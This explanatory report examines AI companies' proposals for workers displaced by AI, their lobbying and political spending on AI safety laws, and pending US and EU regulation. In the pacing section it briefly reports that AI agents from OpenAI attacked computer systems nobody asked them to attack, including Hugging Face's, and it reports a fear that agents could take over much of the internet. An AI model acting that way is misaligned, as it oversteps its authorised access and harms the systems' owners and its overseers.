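The most ambitious idea is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that AI companies would contribute part of the starting money. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that OpenAI leaves the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. The financing would determine who bears the cost. Taxpayers would bear it if the government bought shares at the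 market price, and the companies' existing owners would if companies had to issue new shares to the fund for nothing.

The model for such a fund is Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Alaska's experience also shows that politicians can still reduce what a fund pays out. Since 2016 the state's governors and legislators have repeatedly paid smaller dividends than the original formula would have produced.

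OpenAI also suggests automatic triggers for the safety net. Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash help would rise when measures of job displacement crossed a threshold, and fall again once conditions improved. Congress would have to agree on the measure, the threshold and the payments, but it could do so before an emergency. A trigger would have avoided the gap in pandemic benefits in 2020.

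To pay for all this, OpenAI proposes higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest people, on companies' sustained profits from AI, and on "automated labor". Automated labor would be hard to define. If a law firm keeps its ten clerks but uses AI to handle twice as many contracts, officials would have to decide whether it has automated ten jobs or none. Taxes on profits and capital gains avoid this problem, because the government already measures both.

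The 32-hour week could start without a new law. OpenAI wants employers and unions to run temporary trials at full pay, and to make the shorter week permanent if output doesn't fall. Workers would have to produce 25% more per hour to match the output of a 40-hour week. If AI makes that possible, they get a day off, but their employers have no reason to hire anyone else, so the policy would do little for people who can't find a job.

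### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In June Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework, which matches its proposals to the severity of the problem:

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy workers | Mainly taxpayers; AI companies might contribute shares to the accounts |
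| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have exhausted them or can't find a first job, and possibly limits on how fast companies replace workers | Taxpayers, and companies subject to the limits |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps a universal basic income, and more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching | Possible new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

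At every level, Anthropic wants better statistics, including compulsory reports from AI companies on how people use their models and what happens to workers. It also wants a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble, and modern computer systems for paying benefits. These measures would be useful even if AI destroyed few jobs, and governments could take them now at modest cost.

Other parts of the plan fit the current evidence less well. A tax credit for keeping workers would now go largely to companies that would have kept them anyway, since only about 1% of employees lost their jobs to layoffs in September. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. The plan's monthly payments would help people who can't find a first job, but mainly once unemployment reached about 10%. The evidence of harm is strongest for young jobseekers,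 so it would make more sense to help them earlier. Anthropic does advise governments to watch wages and the number of people in the labour force as well as unemployment.

Anthropic is frank about the evidence for its other suggestions, citing the encouraging American study of wage insurance but also less encouraging ones from Canada and Germany. It later published a review of 56 randomised American trials, in which the offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points on average. If a government offered places to 1,000 people, 20 to 30 more of them would be in work. That gain is worth having if the training is cheap, but it is too small to offset the displacement of one worker in eleven.

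The most demanding proposal is for government to slow the replacement of workers if the economy can't absorb the disruption. Anthropic says every company would have to face the same rules, because one that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others. That is a good reason to ask for a law, and so is the fact that a single company can't do much for workers through its prices. But Congress would need to pass the law before unemployment reached 10%, or companies could replace many workers while it debated. Anthropic has described when it would support such rules, but not what they should require.

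### What the companies pay for themselves

Most of this money would come from governments, but the companies have committed some of their own. Anthropic has promised $350 million, according to Amodei's company announcement. Of this, $200 million is for research, including large trials of policies that might help workers, and $150 million is for a fellowship that places early-career workers with community organisations. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) puts the number of fellows at 1,000.

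The research money could do a lot of good if it identified a programme that works, since governments have often spent far more on retraining without knowing whether it helped. The total would be tiny as direct support for workers. Wage insurance on the old American terms paid up to $10,000 a person, so $350 million would pay the full amount to 35,000 people. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, though most of those layoffs probably had nothing to do with AI.

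OpenAI offers research grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By June it had received more than 400 responses to its request for ideas. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, and recipients become its customers. Neither company has said how much of its profits it would pay towards income support.

Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Amodei accepts that a basic income might require taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He argues that the country should accept some inefficiency to protect employment, because AI's growth would probably more than cover the cost. These are useful admissions from someone who would probably pay more under either tax. But Anthropic's framework lists possible taxes as subjects for research without endorsing any, so legislators can't yet hold the company to a particular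 rate.

### Giving the public a share

A public stake in AI companies would give people some of the profits even if their own work lost value. President Trump seemed open to a similar idea in June 2026. "We're talking about giving back something to the public," he said, according to Fortune (2026), adding that the public would "become very rich". His remarks were not binding and could have meant shares, a tax or a gift.

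The federal government already has two models to build on. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, in return for grants it had mostly already promised. The government owns those shares, and citizens receive no dividend from them. A law passed in July 2025 set up investment accounts for children and gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts can hold only funds that track a broad share index. Anthropic wants to open the accounts to adults and allow shares in AI companies to be held in them, but it concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

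If the public owned 10% of Anthropic at its June valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth $96.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that a year could give each American about $11, or about $110 if the company became ten times as valuable. Stakes in every large AI company would raise the figure, but at that rate a fund would need about $8.5 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a year. A public stake is therefore a way to share the gains from a future boom, and people who lose their jobs before then need other help.

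Ownership would also give the government a reason to want AI companies to prosper. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model, the fund could lose money and voters could see smaller dividends. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A government could reduce the problem by putting the fund under separate managers, or by owning a small share of every large company.

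Senator Bernie Sanders also wants companies to share more of their gains with workers. In October 2025 he proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace people with machines, and seats for workers on company boards. His Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in 2024, would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and bar employers from cutting pay to compensate. OpenAI proposes a voluntary trial of a shorter week, which an employer could abandon if it proved expensive.

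Board seats would give workers a say before their employer automates their jobs, which a dividend from a public fund would not. They would do less for a young bookkeeper whom no company has hired. The robot tax could help such people if Congress spent the money on them, but it has the same difficulty as OpenAI's tax on automated labour, since somebody has to decide when a machine has replaced a person.

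### What governments have done so far

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* calls OpenAI's plan "more visionary and comprehensive than anything that's emerged so far" from policymakers. That may be true of its ideas, but some governments already pay people who lose their jobs, whether or not AI is the cause. Even modest payments help those people more than an ambitious benefit that is still only a proposal.

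| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment | Law since 1970 |
| United States | Investment accounts for children | Law (2025) |
| United States | Federal grants for job courses as short as eight weeks | Law (2025), in effect since July 2026 |
| United States | Compulsory company reports on jobs lost to AI | Bill (2025) |
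| United States | Reopening Trade Adjustment Assistance | Bill (2026) |
| United States | Overtime pay after 32 hours | Bill (2024) |
| United States | Public wealth fund, robot tax | Ideas |
| European Union | Fund for workers who lose their jobs in large layoffs | Law; has covered automation explicitly since 2021 |
| Singapore | Payments to people who lose their jobs, and training allowances | Government programmes in force |
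| China | Limits on dismissing workers to replace them with AI | Rulings under existing labour law |
| Poland | Shorter working hours at full pay | Pilot (2026) |
| Britain | Basic income for workers displaced by AI | Idea |

The United States has no programme specifically for people who lose work to AI. The 1970 law is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's automatic trigger. Anthropic's framework points out that the extra weeks of unemployment benefits can begin late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. The framework suggests a single automatic rule for every state. This would be a much smaller change than a wealth fund and could help more people in the next recession.

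The new grants for short courses will reach some displaced workers, but they fund the kind of brief training whose benefits faded fastest for workers displaced by trade. The reporting bill, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, is better suited to the current evidence. It would make large companies tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of AI. Companies might answer evasively. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs, and almost none said yes in the first year. A few may have had none to report, but saying yes also brings bad publicity and no benefit.

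The European Union's fund helps to pay for retraining, careers advice and business start-ups. A government can normally apply when at least 200 workers lose their jobs. This rule suits a factory closure but not software that lets 50 companies each replace four clerks, and the fund doesn't help when companies stop advertising for clerks instead of dismissing them. The EU also cut the fund's maximum budget sharply in 2024.

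Singapore had long resisted unemployment benefits, but in April 2025 it began paying up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily, had earned no more than S$5,000 a month and take steps to find work. People aged 40 or over who train full-time can also receive up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years. Neither payment requires proof that AI caused a job loss, which avoids the disputes that kept many Americans out of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The unemployment payment is small and brief, but the government introduced it while few people were out of work.

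In China, employers may have to bear the cost of jobs lost to AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man whose company had dismissed him after automating the collection of map data. Arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it wasn't an unforeseeable change that would let an employer end a contract. Rulings like this protect people who already have jobs, but they could also make employers more reluctant to hire. That would hurt young workers, the group that seems to be most affected in the United States.

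Poland is testing the shorter working week that OpenAI recommends. Its labour ministry is subsidising 90 employers that agreed to reduce hours without reducing pay during 2026. The employers volunteered, so the results will be a better guide to employers that like the idea than to the rest. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said in January 2026 that people in government were discussing a basic income for workers in industries that AI disrupts, but this wasn't official policy. The government has so far offered training in AI skills, with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and set up a unit to study AI and work.

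None of these governments has had a large population of permanently displaced workers to support. Their main failing so far is poor preparation, especially in the United States, where the programme for workers who lost jobs to trade has closed and has not been replaced.

### Bruenig's argument and the shrinking tax base

Matt Bruenig, who founded the People's Policy Project, a small left-wing think tank, doubts that AI creates a new problem for the welfare state. Roughly half of all Americans have no job, because they are children, students, pensioners, carers, disabled or unemployed. Governments already know how to pay such people, through pensions, child benefits, disability benefits and unemployment insurance. If AI puts more people out of work, governments can extend these payments to them, and he sees political will as the obstacle.

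This is a useful corrective to the search for new mechanisms. A country that pays pensions to tens of millions of people every month could also pay displaced workers, and it wouldn't need a wealth fund to do so. The American pandemic benefits are good evidence for Bruenig on both points, since Congress greatly reduced poverty within months and then let the payments end.

The most important reply is that mass job loss would also reduce the money available. Anthropic's framework, citing work by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, notes that governments tax pay more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and dividends. If income shifts from workers to owners, tax revenue falls as a share of the economy at the moment when more people need help. The following figures are illustrative:

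| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 120 |
| Pay | 60 | 36 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 84 |
| Tax on pay, at 30% | 18 | 10.8 |
| Tax on capital income, at 15% | 6 | 12.6 |
| Total tax | 24 | 23.4 |

The economy has grown by a fifth, but the government collects slightly less tax than before, and workers have lost 24 in pay. To maintain its old spending and replace half the lost pay, the government would need 36 in tax. It could raise this by taxing capital income at 30%, the same rate as pay. Owners would still keep about 59 after tax, up from 34 before AI.

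So the shrinking tax base doesn't refute Bruenig's argument, as long as AI brings rapid growth and companies can't easily move their profits abroad. The government in the example can afford to help, but only by doubling a tax on the people who own the machines. If wages fell without much growth, or capital moved to countries with lower taxes, there would be much less to redistribute, and political will would not be enough.

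That will is also harder to find when demand for labour falls. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should prioritise full employment over cash payments. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports his reasoning that workers with several job offers can insist on better pay and conditions. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Nurses can give a government a reason to negotiate by going on strike, but people living on a basic income have no work to withhold.

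People who lose their jobs to AI would still have votes, as pensioners do, but at first they may be too few and too scattered to have much influence. Bruenig is probably right that governments know how to support them. It would be safer to pass the necessary taxes and benefits while employers still need most voters to work.

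## What AI companies ask of lawmakers and how they act in politics

AI companies published their plans for displaced workers so recently that few legislators have turned them into bills. Their requests on safety have a longer record. Since 2023, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington have drafted safety rules, and companies have had to decide whether to support, weaken or fight them.

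### OpenAI's request for a licence

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licence of any company that broke them. He also asked for independent audits. Senators remarked that it was unusual for a company to ask for regulation, although Facebook had done so four years earlier.

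Eight days later Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's draft AI Act. He withdrew the remark within two days. Time magazine then reported, citing European Commission documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves. That label would have required risk management, human oversight and documentation. The final law didn't apply it to general-purpose models as a class. It put fairly light duties on most of them and required only the most powerful to undergo testing for serious risks.

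OpenAI's two positions are more compatible than they seem. GPT-3 would probably have fallen below any sensible threshold for a licence, and a model that drafts emails is not dangerous in the way that software for rejecting job applicants is. But OpenAI asked for strict rules in public, where it spoke in general terms, and privately asked for lighter ones when officials had a specific text.

Altman's later testimony is harder to reconcile with his request for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese competitors had advanced a great deal in two years. But Congress had never voted on the agency, so he dropped the idea before it had restricted OpenAI.

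By June 2026 OpenAI had moved part of the way back. It proposed a federal system in which a stronger government testing centre would evaluate frontier models and measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important duties depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. For example, nobody can compare companies' safety reports until there are agreed common tests.

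### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

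OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing penalties for poor precautions that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made several of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. He now says he has mixed feelings about it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

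Preferring a national law is reasonable, but no comparable bill was close to passing Congress in 2024, so OpenAI's position in practice meant having no law. Anthropic was more helpful to the bill's supporters, though it first weakened the text and then endorsed it without much conviction.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which required much less. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state law if it had signed a European code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency, both of which are voluntary.

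OpenAI also used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53, and asked for its private communications about the bill. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidating critics. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. That was a fair question to pursue in the lawsuit, but Encode's messages about a state bill had little to do with it.

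New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules like California's. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

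A company's support for a transparency law is weak evidence that it defers to lawmakers, because the main companies were already publishing the kind of plans these laws require. The laws are still useful because a company can no longer stop publishing when it has bad news. But neither state gained the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, though both legislatures had originally voted for some form of that power.

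### Attempts to override the states

Companies that object to rules that differ from state to state often ask for preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies get relief from state laws in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety law to replace them.

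Amodei opposed the freeze in a newspaper article. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he called ten years far too long for a technology changing this quickly and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Its supporters failed again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

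In 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered defenders of state AI laws federal requirements for developers in exchange for overriding those laws. Their June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

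Opponents of preemption were by then well organised. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and many other groups told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026). Such slowness has usually been a reason to doubt legislatures, but here it also protected the state laws, which were the only AI safety laws the country had.

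### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

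The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. They gave their own money. OpenAI said in June that it had no political fund for its employees, had given nothing to candidates or campaigns, and neither directed Leading the Future nor knew how it operated. It promised to announce any change in its approach. Anthropic announced in February a gift of $20 million in company money to Public First's parent organisation.

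An executive's money is different from the company's, since OpenAI's other employees remain free to support the opposite side. But Brockman helps to run OpenAI, and legislators know where his fortune comes from. They could reasonably suspect that voting against Leading the Future's wishes would displease OpenAI's management, whatever the company says. Anthropic's gift is easier to judge because the company has to answer for it, but it is still a developer's attempt to choose its regulators.

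Some of the spending was hard for voters to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

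The networks' most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and supports regulation. By The Intercept's slightly lower count, the race accounted for about 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

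Leading the Future did badly in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, though the year was bad for Republicans generally. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

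Despite these defeats, the money may have bought influence, since a politician who would have won anyway may still return a donor's calls. The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Most of Leading the Future's later spending went to candidates in safe seats, a change of tactics that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes to a backlash from both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why an industry might favour safe seats. Cryptocurrency groups spread small sums among candidates who are nearly certain to win, which rewards friends of the industry and improves the groups' apparent success rate. The main crypto network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

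The results are better evidence that voters can resist an industry's money once they care about the issue. Stigler's theory of capture depends on the public finding a subject too dull to follow, which was not true of AI in 2026.

### Anthropic's proposals from June to November

Until 2026 Amodei mainly asked for transparency laws. In June of that year he called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described this as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. The accompanying framework on Anthropic's website, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold that Europe uses for its strictest duties, if the developer had over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending.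 Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, because companies that choose their own would tend to choose lenient ones.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says that company representatives had promoted it quietly. It was weaker than the June framework in several respects, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, showed. Amodei's November proposals were much closer to the framework, and in places went further:

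| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent evaluators, with a system for rating and assigning them | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators working inside each company |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Government can block or deter its release | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Government can block its release, training or internal use, under a defined procedure |
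| State safety laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong | Overrides the laws of California, New York and Illinois | States can go further in most areas |
| Speed of development | No limit | No general limit | Waiting period before a new model can help to build the next |

The October draft would have required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop. He also credited it with good rules on company security.

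Involving a court is defensible. The Pentagon had recently punished Anthropic in a dispute over military uses, so the company had reason to fear an official who could block its products without anyone else's approval. But that fear doesn't explain why the bill lets evaluators certify themselves or lists only harms on the developer's side. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it.

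The episode is a good reason to judge companies by the text they give legislators. The draft that came between Amodei's June and November essays would have written weaker rules into law, and the public learned about it from a leak. Someone who read only the essays would see steady movement towards stricter rules.

### Pacing, and whom it would slow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI down. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because, he wrote, AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, then setting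 common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then reaching an agreement with rivals such as China. Companies would need government support for some of this coordination because competition law restricts agreements to hold back a product.

By November, Amodei had proposed a more specific limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation on five principles, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He would prefer to pause such research altogether while governments negotiate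 an international agreement.

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called its warnings part of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Compulsory audits would be harder for small rivals to afford, as drug trials are for small drug companies.

Anthropic's main reply is that its rules would not apply to new companies. Lawfare, a website on law and security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller developers, and the June thresholds would exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue. This exemption answers most of the charge but reduces safety somewhat, because a small company can also build something dangerous. A rival would still face the full costs as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

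The waiting period is a poor way to protect an incumbent. It would delay models well ahead of existing ones, so a company catching up would lose less time than Anthropic or OpenAI. The October draft's weak limits on government are better evidence for the charge of self-interest, but they would have protected Anthropic more from regulators than from competitors.

Amodei also asked Congress to leave existing liability law alone. He wrote that complying with an AI law "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted rules mainly for its own convenience would usually ask for that protection.

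### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic's voluntary promises have changed more than the laws it supported have. In 2023 it said it would stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular risk reports and separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

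Kaplan may be right about the effect of a lone pause. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. The change shows why a legislature might want to write such a commitment into law even when a company has already made it.

Anthropic voluntarily moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some launches and would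 try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

Under Lifland's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait could matter more, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both estimates depend on a speculative model of AI progress. The commercial sacrifice may be much greater than the gain in time, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses than that the world is safer.

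Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can more easily get others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic has given his criticism some support. Kornbluh notes that, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

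### Congress and the White House

On 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
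|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

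MONITOR would create something close to the licence that Altman requested in 2023. Altman and Brockman published a call in December for standards that keep people in control of AI, but their position on MONITOR will be better evidence of whether OpenAI still wants such a licence.

SAFE is the strictest of the three and would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to outsiders. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, which is later than the period Amodei warned about in September, the following 6 to 12 months.

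Congress has improved its proposals a great deal in one year, but they have not yet protected anyone. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of a vote, but the president can veto any bill that passes. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

The executive branch has acted faster and less consistently. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. By June 2026 Trump had issued his own order, which gave government a somewhat greater role in testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. The accord was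 voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Officials have since put more pressure on the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The White House's AI task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as effectively approval before release, while Kornbluh calls the government's testing voluntary, secret and not rigorous enough. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company may submit a model voluntarily if it fears what officials will do otherwise.

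Such an arrangement can stop a bad release sooner than any bill now in Congress. But without a statute, a company has no published standard to meet, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the president. The current president or a new one could also abandon the arrangement in a day.

California may again act before Washington. Kornbluh reports that an expert study commissioned by Newsom recommends requiring developers to prove they can shut a model down, and letting the state order them to do so. Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier. His change of direction suggests that the legislature was right about the requirement, or at least that the risk has become easier to see.

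### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, which the United States lacks, but little record of enforcing it against frontier model developers. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

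The European Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it also proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

An older privacy law worked faster. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. The authority already had powers, staff and a broad rule to apply, so it did not have to wait for a law about chatbots. But its job was to protect privacy, and it had no comparable power over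 a model that might help someone build a weapon.

The new rules formally fill that gap, but four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use them well. The Commission took two years to go from opening its case against X under the Digital Services Act to imposing the first fine. At that speed, a case against an AI developer that began in August 2026 would reach a first fine in the summer of 2028.

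## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic spent much of 2026 asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models. In February it refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for all lawful purposes. The department then excluded the company as a risk to national security. The case tests whether a developer can refuse an elected government's demand and still claim to respect democratic control of its technology.

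### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI selects and attacks targets by itself. Officials still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

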